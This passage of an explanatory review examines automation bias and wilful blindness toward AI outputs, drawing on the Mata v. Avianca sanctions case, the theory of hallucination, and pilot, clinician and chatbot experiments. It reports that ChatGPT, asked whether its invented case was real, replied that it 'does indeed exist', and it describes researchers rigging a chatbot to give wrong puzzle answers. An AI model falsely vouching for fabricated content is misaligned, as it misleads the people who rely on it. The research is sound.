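# Do people accept machine answers as truth? Automation bias and wilful blindness toward AI outputs

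## What do "automation bias" and "wilful blindness" mean?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or the absence of one, instead of seeking and weighing other evidence. Psychologists began measuring it in the early 1990s in pilots using simulators, and researchers have since looked for it in doctors and chatbot users. Wilful blindness is deliberately not finding out about something one suspects and could confirm. Under the legal doctrine of the same name, a court may treat this avoidance as knowledge. Writers on organisations use the term more loosely, for leaders who don't look into problems they would rather not find. Both can lead someone to accept a false answer that a few minutes of checking would have exposed.

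A federal lawsuit in New York produced a well-documented example. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had struck his knee during a flight, and Avianca replied that he had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, had only ever practised in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. So he turned to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which he took for a "super search engine". He told it to argue that the deadline did not apply, then asked for supporting cases, and then for more. At least six of the cases it gave him did not exist, and Schwartz quoted them in a brief. He did not have the right to appear in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief under penalty of perjury. LoDuca had read it for style but had not opened any of the cases.

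In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge Castel reconstructed what the lawyers Schwartz and LoDuca knew. Schwartz had looked up one of the cases, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", and found nothing. His testimony leaves open whether he did so before filing the brief or only before answering the court's later order to produce the case. He said he had assumed ChatGPT was finding it somewhere: "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed." In March, Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not locate seven of the decisions, and LoDuca passed their filing on to Schwartz without reading it. In April the court ordered copies, and the two men handed over excerpts that ChatGPT had written. The "Varghese" text begins with a claim over one man's death, then turns to a different man who was denied boarding on an overbooked flight from Bangkok. When Schwartz eventually asked ChatGPT whether the case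 was real, it replied that the case "does indeed exist". Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on them and their firm.

Courts have seen many more such filings since. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions about them. It held an estimated 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about nine-tenths of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 12 October 2026 it held 2,184 cases, according to the company Vaquill. It includes only filings that somebody caught. It also can't show how common they are among lawyers who use chatbots, because nobody has counted the lawyers who used one over the same months and checked its work.

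### How a language model produces text

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that engineers first train to continue text as people would write it and then train further to answer questions. The first stage uses an enormous body of human writing, cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, as the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes. It assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training adjusts its internal numbers to make the token the human writer used more probable. To produce text, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats the process with the longer text.

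Nothing in that procedure checks a sentence against the world. People write many true things, so a good imitation of their writing contains many too. A model learns spelling, grammar and the layout of a legal citation almost perfectly because they follow patterns that recur constantly. But no pattern reveals which decision begins on page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, because that is an arbitrary fact. "Varghese" had a citation in the proper form, a panel of three real appeals judges and a docket number that belonged to another case.

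Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turned this into a theorem ("hallucination" is the field's word for a plausible falsehood in a model's output). Their trick is to use the model as a judge of statements. It counts a statement as valid if it gives that statement a probability above a set threshold, and it faces a test in which half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods. Call the share it misjudges *m*. Then the share of errors in the text that the same model writes obeys

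error rate ≥ 2*m* − *V*/*E* − *δ*

where *V* and *E* are the numbers of valid and false statements that could plausibly occur, and *δ* measures how badly the model's probabilities fit the text it learned from, which the paper argues is small after the first stage of training. Birthdays show the bound at work. Every person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so *V*/*E* is tiny. If a birthday never appears in the training text the judge can do little better than toss a coin, *m* comes close to one half, and the bound on the error rate climbs towards 100%. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect wrong answers on at least a fifth of birthdays.

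The result holds even if the training text contains no mistakes. A model could escape it by always answering "I don't know", but it would then fail at its task of imitating human writing. The bound applies to the model after the first stage of training, and engineers then train it further on human feedback. People rate answers, a second program learns to predict the ratings, and the language model shifts towards answers that score well. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites evidence that this kind of training improves truthfulness on several tests, but also a warning that the predicted rating is an imperfect stand-in for truth and can favour answers that merely sound right. Kalai and colleagues put more weight on how developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten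 chance of being right is therefore worth a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" is worth nothing. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Models have improved since, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, attribute a growing share of the gains to work done after the initial training. They also call performance "jagged", because leading systems that answer expert science questions still miscount the objects in a picture. Search also helps by letting a tool base its answer on documents it retrieves, but the tool can still make mistakes when it writes the answer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues which found that legal research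 tools of this kind hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Lawyers now use newer products, and the rates may well have fallen. Even so, readers can't pick out the remaining false answers by how they read, because they read just like the others.

People have judged machine intelligence by imitation since 1950, when Alan Turing proposed testing whether people could mistake computers for humans. In *Deceitful Media*, Natale (2021) traces how designers built on that idea and points out that it can work without fooling anyone, because people carry over the habits of human conversation to machines they know are machines.

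### Automation bias and its neighbours

Later work most often quotes the definition of automation bias by the psychologist Mosier and her colleagues, who ran the early cockpit experiments. According to this definition, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on algorithms in hiring, people use the machine's cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is doing something wrong because the machine advised it, as when a pilot follows an automated checklist and shuts down a healthy engine. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a pilot lets the aircraft drift off its altitude because no alert has sounded, though the altimeter shows the drift. Chatbot users can make both kinds. Schwartz's citations were commission errors. Someone who asks a chatbot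 to list the risky clauses in a contract, and signs because the list is short, may be making an omission error.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that an error counts as automation bias only if contrary evidence was within reach. A pilot who obeys a wrong instruction when every instrument agrees with it has made a mistake but is not biased. Evidence is within reach if a person with the training the job requires could have recognised the conflict with reasonable effort. This excludes evidence that would take an unreasonable amount of time to get, and cases in which an employer has given the operator more decisions than anyone could check. Schwartz easily meets the condition, because he knew of free websites that display a reported decision when someone types in its citation.

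Complacency is an older and narrower term. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a questionnaire for measuring it, gives three conditions: a person is monitoring an automated system, monitors it less often than the situation requires, and performs worse as a result. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Automation bias also appears without such competition, for example when a person's only task is to read an electrocardiogram with the machine's interpretation beside it.

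Trust is an attitude and reliance is conduct, and one can occur without much of the other. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think software for predicting reoffending was especially reliable but preferred to use it anyway, because it lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions. The goal is suitable reliance, not more trust. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* gives the standard view that suitable reliance depends on knowing what a system can and cannot do.

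Researchers measure reliance by the follow rate, the share of cases in which a person adopts the machine advice they receive. Overriding advice means rejecting it. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. A person can avoid over-reliance entirely by overriding everything, but they would also reject all the good advice, so a low follow rate doesn't show skill. The skill is discrimination, or how well a person tells right advice from wrong, and researchers have to measure it separately.

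### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person does not consult contrary evidence that is available. In the strong form, the person knows of the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway. They regard weak bias as a kind of negligence and strong bias as an unwarranted surrender of judgement.

Their example of the weak form is an experiment reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell and colleagues, 2017), in which 120 medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system that sometimes gave wrong alerts. Students often accepted these alerts, in part because they looked at less of the information that could have shown they were wrong. Their example of the strong form is a 2025 study by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells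 in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's estimate in view. In 67 of 560 cases, the experts dropped their own estimate for a conflicting one from the AI. The switch improved the answer in 29 cases and made a correct answer wrong in 38.

The experts may have been unsure of themselves and sensibly taken a second opinion. Jovchevski and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that over-trust depends on how good the system is, not on how confident the user is. They imagine a loan officer who knows that a scoring program has had little data on people with irregular incomes. He thinks one such applicant is creditworthy, though he isn't sure, but he accepts the program's "high risk" label because the program has usually been right. This example is convincing because the officer knows the program's specific flaw. The pathologists' case is less clear. None of them could tell in advance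 whether a given switch would be among the 29 or the 38, so counting only the 38 as bias means judging their decisions by how they turned out.

### Three ways to end up with a false answer

Automation bias and wilful blindness can both lead a person to accept a false machine answer. In weak automation bias, the person does not look for evidence against the answer. In strong automation bias, they find contrary evidence but defer to the machine. In wilful blindness, they avoid looking because of what they might find. From the outside, wilful blindness resembles weak automation bias because the person checks nothing in either case.

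The Mata record contains all of these. LoDuca signed the brief without checking the cases, though he was trusting Schwartz, a colleague of more than twenty-five years, who had passed on the chatbot's answer. By his own account, Schwartz checked but deferred to the chatbot. He searched for "Varghese", found nothing, and blamed the search. Castel did not accept that account for the later weeks. By the time of the April filing, Schwartz had read Avianca's objection, understood that the court could not find the cases either, and failed to find another of them himself. Castel concluded that Schwartz was aware of a high probability that the cases did not exist and "consciously avoided confirming that fact", which is close to the legal test for wilful blindness.

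Whether someone looked at contrary evidence is the easiest thing to establish. An experimenter can make the evidence available and log who opens it, and an investigator can ask for search histories. But people can open a page without taking it in. *Black Box Warning*, an article on chatbots in infectious-disease medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues as saying that automated cues discourage people from seeking other information and from fully processing what they have. Parasuraman and Manzey found little evidence on whether people who see contrary information and still err have weighed and discounted it or barely registered it.

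To show that a person deferred, researchers therefore need to record the person's own judgement before the machine's answer appears, as Rosbach and colleagues did. Klingbeil and colleagues did the same in 2024 with a game in which players decided whether to cooperate with a stranger. Among players who had already judged the stranger very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated when they got no advice, and 44% did so when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. The same advice labelled as a human expert's had no significant effect. If the researchers had asked only for the final decision, they could not have told whether these players had changed their minds or had never formed a judgement of their own.

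Avoidance is the hardest to show because it depends on a state of mind. The evidence must show that the person suspected something, that an easy check was available, and that they skipped it because of what it would likely reveal. Letters, warnings and half-finished searches can establish the suspicion. The best evidence of motive is a comparison. If people check readily when a bad result would not hurt them, but stop when it would lose them a case or a bonus, and checking takes the same effort both times, then effort and inattention do not explain the difference.

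The record in one British case falls well short of that. In October 2025 West Midlands Police gave a safety committee in Birmingham a document supporting a ban on visiting fans of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv. It cited a match against West Ham United that had never taken place and that Microsoft's chatbot Copilot had invented. *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee, records that the chief constable denied on 1 December that an AI search was the source, and on 6 January attributed the match to a Google search, before he wrote to correct himself. The committee found that the force "failed to do even basic due diligence". It accepted that nobody had told the chief constable about Copilot, although others in the force knew by then, but criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". He had known since 1 December that members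 of parliament suspected an AI tool. The report offers no evidence on whether he suspected one himself and preferred not to ask.

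## Do pilots, doctors and analysts catch their machines' errors?

Trained people often miss their machines' errors, even when the information that would expose an error is on the screen. Researchers have found this in cockpits and hospitals, with aids that raise alarms, suggest diagnoses or write a full opinion. In several of these studies, people still did better overall with the machine than without it. Experience seems to help people reject a wrong suggestion more than it helps them notice a problem the machine has missed.

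### Pilots in the simulator

Aviation experts blamed many accidents on human error, and the industry responded by automating more of the flying. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, suspected that automation would also create opportunities for new kinds of error.

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, whose instruments are mostly computer screens, on simulated flights. The automation sometimes failed to report a problem and sometimes reported one that did not exist. In one event it reported an engine fire, though the other indicators showed no sign of one. Pilots shut down the engine and, when explaining why, recalled several confirming indicators that the simulator had not shown. Mosier calls this "phantom memory" in *Searching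 for coherence in a correspondence world* (2009). She thinks experience contributes to it, because pilots who know the signs of an engine fire tend to see what they expect.

Phantom memory makes it harder to tell weak automation bias from strong. A pilot may sincerely but wrongly say she checked the other instruments, so researchers can't establish from an interview whether she looked. They also can't tell whether the false memory contributed to her decision or formed afterwards, to make sense of what she had done.

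Pilots who felt more accountable for how they used the automation verified it more often and made fewer errors. This is only a correlation, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. In a later experiment, Mosier's group gave pilots conflicting readings and asked for a diagnosis. The pilots responded to the conflict by taking longer, looking at more information and double-checking more of it. Under time pressure, however, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant readings and diagnosed the problem less accurately.

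Mosier argues more broadly that modern cockpits require a different kind of judgement from older ones. Early pilots judged height, distance and weather largely by eye, and with practice they learned to recognise when a situation looked right. Pilots of modern airliners get most of their information from screens and have to notice when one reading doesn't fit the others. This takes slow, step-by-step reasoning, yet designers often present the data as simple pictures that encourage pilots to take only a quick look.

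She gives the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed into mountains near Strasbourg in January 1992. The pilots apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. But the system was in a different mode, in which the setting "–33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet a minute, and the aircraft came down at almost that rate. The crew had missed a setting that did not fit their plan. They were not following bad advice, because the automation did what they had set it to do.

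A Sriwijaya Air jet crashed in Indonesia in January 2021, killing 62 people. *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* (Spichak, 2024) reports that the Indonesian authorities blamed both a faulty autothrottle, the system that controls engine power, and the pilots' automation bias, which had kept them from monitoring the aircraft themselves.

We can't learn from accidents how often crews miss errors, because investigators look at flights that ended badly. A simulator study in which every pilot has an automated aid can't show how many misses the aid causes, because people overlook things on any long monitoring task. Researchers also need to know how many events similar people would miss without the aid.

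### The same events with and without an aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made that comparison in an experiment they published in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes it in full. Each of 80 undergraduates worked at a screen with several tasks running at once. They used a joystick to keep a moving target lined up with an aircraft symbol, which required almost constant attention. They also had to press a red or blue button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map, and to watch four gauges and press a button when one entered its red zone. Half of the students had an automated monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended a response.

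Each student faced 100 events over eight sessions of just over eight minutes each. The aid gave no instruction for six of the events and a wrong one for another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always right, so a student who looked at the relevant gauge would have known what to do.

Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six events on which it was silent, or 3%. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the same six, or 41%. They also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, about two-thirds. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six. (Skitka's discussion says that aided students responded to 65% of the silent events, but her averages give 59%.)

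The aid was still worth having. Aided students responded correctly to more events overall, and the averages show where they gained and lost:

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Said nothing | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

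The last figure for wrong instructions comes from subtracting the other two from the unaided students' total. The aid added about 11 correct responses where it worked and lost about 6 where it failed. Because it failed on only 12 events, each failure lost roughly four times as many correct responses as each right instruction added. If students behaved the same way however often the aid failed, it would stop improving their total once it failed on about one event in five. But people who saw it fail that often might watch the gauges more closely.

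The students underestimated the aid's reliability, so their errors did not come from thinking it infallible. It was 94% reliable both in announcing events and in its instructions, but on average they put each figure at about 82%. Their view of its role mattered more. Students who thought it made them more accurate, or that they could leave the monitoring to it, made more errors of both kinds, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.66. Students who estimated that it failed more often made fewer errors. Skitka writes the opposite, that the students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but her correlations between errors and estimated failures are negative. They may be negative simply because students who caught more failures remembered more of them.

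The participants were undergraduates earning course credit, and their aid failed far more often than an airliner's instruments do. The experiment shows that an aid can cause people to miss events they would otherwise have caught, but not how often this happens in real cockpits.

Airliners also have two pilots, and the second might catch what the first misses. Skitka tested this with 144 students, of whom 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, one student flew while the other helped monitor the system and did multiplication sums, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The students missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed an average of 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Having a partner made no significant difference to either number. A comparison of this size could have missed a small benefit, but it would probably have shown a large one. Skitka had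 expected that a second person might help, but she also cites a large body of research showing that people put in less effort when they share a task. She adds that automation bias remained a problem in a companion NASA study in which professional pilots flew in pairs.

### Doctors and wrong suggestions

Doctors have an advantage over Skitka's students, because they have trained for years to make the judgements the machine advises them on. In 2012 Kate Goddard and colleagues published a systematic review of automation bias that drew heavily on medical studies. They proposed counting what researchers call "negative consultations", in which a clinician first gets the answer right, then sees wrong advice and changes to the wrong answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate in the review ranged from 6% to 11% across several medical fields. Most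 of these studies concerned yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to prescribe a drug, and few involved images. The paper also cites a meta-analysis of this research in which erroneous decision aids raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%. A relative increase of that size would turn 20 wrong judgements in every 100 into about 25.

Those numbers are lower than the error rates among Skitka's students, but the two aren't directly comparable because they have different denominators. A negative consultation can happen only when the machine is wrong and the clinician was initially right. If a system errs in one case out of ten, negative consultations can't exceed 10% of all cases, even if every doctor follows every wrong suggestion. A rate of 7% could mean that most of the wrong suggestions led doctors to abandon a correct answer. To learn how well doctors catch errors, researchers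 have to look at the cases where the machine was wrong.

*Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, in which software had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in about a quarter of the cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with drugs to correct the heart rhythm and prevent clots.

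Radiologists did much worse in a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the design. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image was a category that they believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the system seem somewhat credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

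| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The first column shows how accurate the radiologists were with a correct suggestion in front of them. Part of the difference is therefore the help they got from correct suggestions, and the figures don't show how much. Spichak's popular account comes close to treating the first column as their normal accuracy and the difference as harm done by the AI when it describes a drop in "cancer-detecting accuracy". The radiologists were also choosing a category on a scale, which is not the same as finding or missing a cancer.

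The table does show how well the radiologists told right advice from wrong. When the suggestion was right, giving the correct category meant agreeing with it, so the first column is also the rate at which they followed right advice. Inexperienced radiologists agreed with right suggestions 79.7% of the time. When the suggestion was wrong, they gave a wrong category 80.2% of the time. Some may have chosen a wrong category other than the one suggested, so they followed wrong advice at most 80.2% of the time. If nearly all of their wrong answers did match the suggestion, the inexperienced group accepted right and wrong advice about equally often. The very experienced group accepted 82.3% of the right suggestions and at most 54.5% of the wrong ones. Their experience helped, though they still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

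A system that errs in 12 of 40 cases would be a poor product, and it would normally err on hard cases, where a doctor is also likely to struggle. An experimenter who picks the errors can put them on images that a doctor reading alone would get right. Dratsch's figures therefore measure how radiologists respond to a supposed AI's advice, but they don't predict how many errors a hospital would see.

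Other experiments also measured how accurate people were without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites one with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, and wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below what they achieved without help. In another, described by Spichak, 40 clinicians looked for tears in a knee ligament on MRI scans. Their accuracy rose from 87.2% alone to 96.4% with AI. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining errors to automation bias, which is fewer than two scans in 100, while the AI had reduced errors by about nine in 100. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would have good reason to buy the system, although some patients would get a wrong diagnosis that their doctor would not have made alone.

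### Pathologists, anchoring and time pressure

Experts can also follow a machine's advice only partly, which a count of accepted and rejected suggestions does not capture. Rosbach and colleagues studied this with the tumour-cell experiment from the previous section. The experts judged 20 images, with at least two weeks between their unaided and aided estimates, and had a time limit on half of the images in each round.

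The AI improved the experts' estimates overall and reduced the harm time pressure did when they worked alone. In 38 cases, about 7% of the total, experts switched from a right answer to a wrong one. These switches were no more frequent under time pressure, but they were more serious, with final answers further from the truth.

Rosbach and colleagues then looked for anchoring, the tendency to let an initial piece of information pull one's judgement towards it. Researchers often measure this pull by the weight of advice:

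weight of advice = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

where *I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* is the advice and *F* is the final estimate. Suppose a pathologist first says that 40% of the cells are tumour cells, the AI says 60%, and the pathologist settles on 50%. The weight is 10/20, or one half. A weight of zero means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of one means they adopted it completely. The pathologist in this example would not have surrendered to the machine, but the machine would have moved the answer by ten points.

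The ratio is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate. It falls below zero if a person moves away from the advice and rises above one if they overshoot it. Rosbach and colleagues therefore used a regression to estimate how strongly each expert's final answer depended on their own earlier answer and on the AI's. The expert's own answer had slightly more influence than the AI's. Time pressure increased the AI's influence, but the expert's own answer still counted for a little more.

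They treat this as evidence of anchoring, but they also note that giving independent, well-meant advice a weight of about one half is generally rational, since the average of two independent estimates tends to be more accurate than either. People usually give advice less weight, about 30% on average. In a study that Rosbach and colleagues cite, general practitioners gave an AI's cancer-risk estimates a weight of about 0.54. By the one-half standard, both the doctors and the pathologists made fairly good use of the advice on average. But an average doesn't show whether they gave good advice more weight than bad advice, which is what protects patients.

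Some of the AI's apparent influence may also have come from the experts looking at each image a second time when they saw its estimate. Because the AI was usually near the truth, an expert who ignored it but made a better estimate on the second look would often land closer to it, and the regression could attribute some of that improvement to the AI. Some of the 38 harmful switches may likewise have come from ordinary variation between two readings two weeks apart. The study had no group that estimated the images twice without AI, which would have helped measure these effects.

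### Physicians and chatbots

Besides giving a category or a percentage, a chatbot can list possible diagnoses for a doctor, argue for one of them and suggest the next test. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports the results of a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians each had an hour for up to six written cases. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and researchers also gave half of them access to GPT-4, then a leading model. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4 working alone on the same cases scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who didn't have it.

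If physicians had accepted everything the chatbot wrote, they should have scored close to the model alone. Their lower scores look more like under-reliance than automation bias, although some physicians may have asked poor questions or never seen the model's best answer. These physicians also had to decide what to ask and when, whereas in Dratsch's experiment a suggestion appeared next to every image.

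A more direct test of automation bias is to give doctors wrong advice on purpose. In a 2025 randomised trial, Qazi and colleagues gave some physicians chatbot recommendations that contained deliberate errors. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised study of this kind, which found significant automation bias in physicians' diagnostic reasoning when a leading language model was wrong. So physicians can make too little use of a good model and still follow a bad answer. Their overall trust in chatbots may be low, but they don't reliably distrust the wrong answers.

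Errors in real chatbot output may be easier to catch. In a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical AI system from Google, general cardiologists assessed complex cases with the system's help. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that the cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of its responses and described many of them as mild. One response assumed the patient's sex, and another reported a heart scan feature that was not in the record. When the cardiologists asked about a hallucination, the system corrected itself, whereas the chatbot in the Mata case answered that its invented decision was real. Cardiologists who worked with AMIE made fewer errors overall, and evaluators preferred their assessments.

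The trial's conclusion that cardiologists caught most hallucinations is encouraging, but the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists themselves, so it excludes any false statement they accepted as true. Researchers who plant errors avoid this problem because they know where every error is, but the planted errors may be cruder or subtler than a real model's.

Most randomised trials of chatbots in medicine use written cases, in which someone has already collected the relevant facts. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested advice given during a spoken consultation with a simulated patient, while the physician was still asking questions and forming a view. An early suggestion might change which questions the doctor asks, so the doctor might never collect the evidence that would have shown the suggestion to be wrong. Trials that use written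 cases can't reveal this kind of error.

### National-security decisions

Automation bias worries military planners because a system may advise on whom to attack. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it a significant challenge in national security and military operations. The paper says over-reliance on automated systems has already caused harm, including false legal accusations and deaths. These cases show that the problem is serious, but not which users are most at risk.

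Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). The participants did an identification task in a national-security scenario and could revise their answers after receiving advice. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little more, then levelled off among those who knew the most. People's decisions also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the aid was said to be.

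The participants were members of the public. Intelligence analysts and officers have training in the subject, access to other sources and colleagues who review their work, any of which could change the result. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that a little knowledge of AI may make a person more willing to defer to it than no knowledge at all. Horowitz and Kahn measured knowledge of AI, whereas the medical studies compare people by their experience of the job. A senior analyst could be an expert on an adversary's air force but know only a little about AI, and so trust it too much.

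### How far does expertise protect?

The best evidence that expertise protects people comes from doctors who had to judge a specific wrong suggestion. Dratsch's most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced when the supposed AI was wrong. Among Rosbach's pathologists, those with more professional experience relied less on the AI. Rosbach also cites a 2005 study by Dreiseitl and Binder, in which less experienced physicians were more likely to change a diagnosis when a decision aid disagreed with them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI outputs more often.

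Relying less on a machine is only a benefit if the expert still accepts its good advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that lists of possible diagnoses from a language model significantly improved the accuracy of less experienced physicians but not of specialists, and that biased responses greatly reduced the gains. The specialists may have had little to learn from the lists, or may have paid them little attention. Dratsch's results are stronger evidence of skill, because the very experienced radiologists accepted right suggestions as often as their juniors and rejected more of the wrong ones.

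Among pilots, by contrast, Mosier's group found that experienced people were more susceptible to omission errors, and phantom memory shows how knowledge of what usually happens can fill in evidence that isn't there. A radiologist shown a wrong category can compare it with the image in front of her, but a pilot whose system gives no alert has to decide unprompted to check a particular instrument. Experience makes it easier to recognise a problem once one looks, but years of reliable equipment may give a pilot less reason to look. This would explain the difference between the two professions, although the studies also differ in their tasks, their decades and whether people had to divide their attention between several jobs.

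The pathologists who were more confident in their estimates when working alone relied less on the AI, while those who were more confident when using it relied on it more. A doctor's confidence in an aided diagnosis is therefore a poor sign that the doctor has checked the machine's answer, since some of that confidence may come from the machine having given the same answer.

The findings on time pressure conflict. Under time pressure, Mosier's pilots searched less thoroughly and Rosbach's pathologists relied more on the AI, though the pathologists did not make harmful switches more often. Rosbach and colleagues also cite one study in which people relied more on automation under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less. The results may differ partly because the quickest option depends on the task. A hurried pathologist can copy a number from the screen, but someone who already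 knows the answer may find it quicker to act than to read the machine's advice.

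## How often do people accept a chatbot's wrong answer in experiments?

In the most direct test so far, people who asked a chatbot for help and got a wrong answer adopted it almost three-quarters of the time. When they earned money for right answers and learned after each question whether they had been right, they adopted fewer wrong answers, but still more than half. In a second set of experiments, people who could get an answer from a chatbot almost stopped saying "I don't know". The researchers arranged the chatbot's errors in both sets, so the rates measure how people respond to wrong answers, not how often they encounter them.

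### Puzzles with a rigged chatbot

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, by Shaw and Nave (2026) of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, reports three experiments with 1,372 people. The experiments used puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer tends to come to mind first. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10. A few seconds of arithmetic would expose the mistake, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

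Each participant typed answers to seven puzzles. Those with access to AI had a chat window in the survey running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could ask anything or ignore. When someone asked about the puzzle on the screen, hidden instructions made it give the right answer for about half of the puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer for the rest. It added a short explanation in both cases.

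In Study 1, 359 people worked on puzzles in person, 121 without a chatbot and 238 with one. Those with a chatbot opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Across all the puzzles where the chatbot was set to give a wrong answer, including those where people never opened the chat, they followed the wrong answer about 42% of the time.

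People solved 45.8% of the puzzles without the chatbot, 71.0% with it when the researchers had set it to give right answers, and 31.5% when they had set it to give wrong ones. The figures with the chatbot include puzzles on which people never opened the chat, so it must have made a bigger difference to those who used it.

Some people who followed a wrong answer would have given the same answer without help. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that tempt people working alone, and people without the chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Someone who thinks "10 cents" and then reads it in the chatbot's reply has had a mistake confirmed without changing their mind. Shaw and Nave didn't record what people thought before they asked, so the 79.8% mixes these cases with real changes of mind. The accuracy figures are better evidence of harm. Who had the chatbot and when it was wrong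 were both random, so its wrong answers caused the drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5%.

People with the chatbot were also more confident, rating their overall confidence at 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for people without it. A little of this extra confidence was justified, because they solved about 51% of the puzzles across both right and wrong chatbot answers, about five percentage points more than people working alone. But people who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident, and nobody in this study told them which answers were wrong.

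People who reported more trust in AI followed the chatbot's wrong answers more often, and people who scored higher on a two-minute reasoning test followed them less often. Both patterns held when Shaw and Nave pooled the three experiments. However, participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so some may have reported more trust because they had just relied on the chatbot.

### A deadline, then money and feedback

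In Study 2, 485 people had the chatbot for every puzzle but one, which measured their accuracy without it. About half had 30 seconds for each puzzle, and running out of time counted as a wrong answer. The deadline lowered accuracy with or without the chatbot. On the puzzle people did alone, accuracy was 46.9% without a deadline and 32.6% with one.

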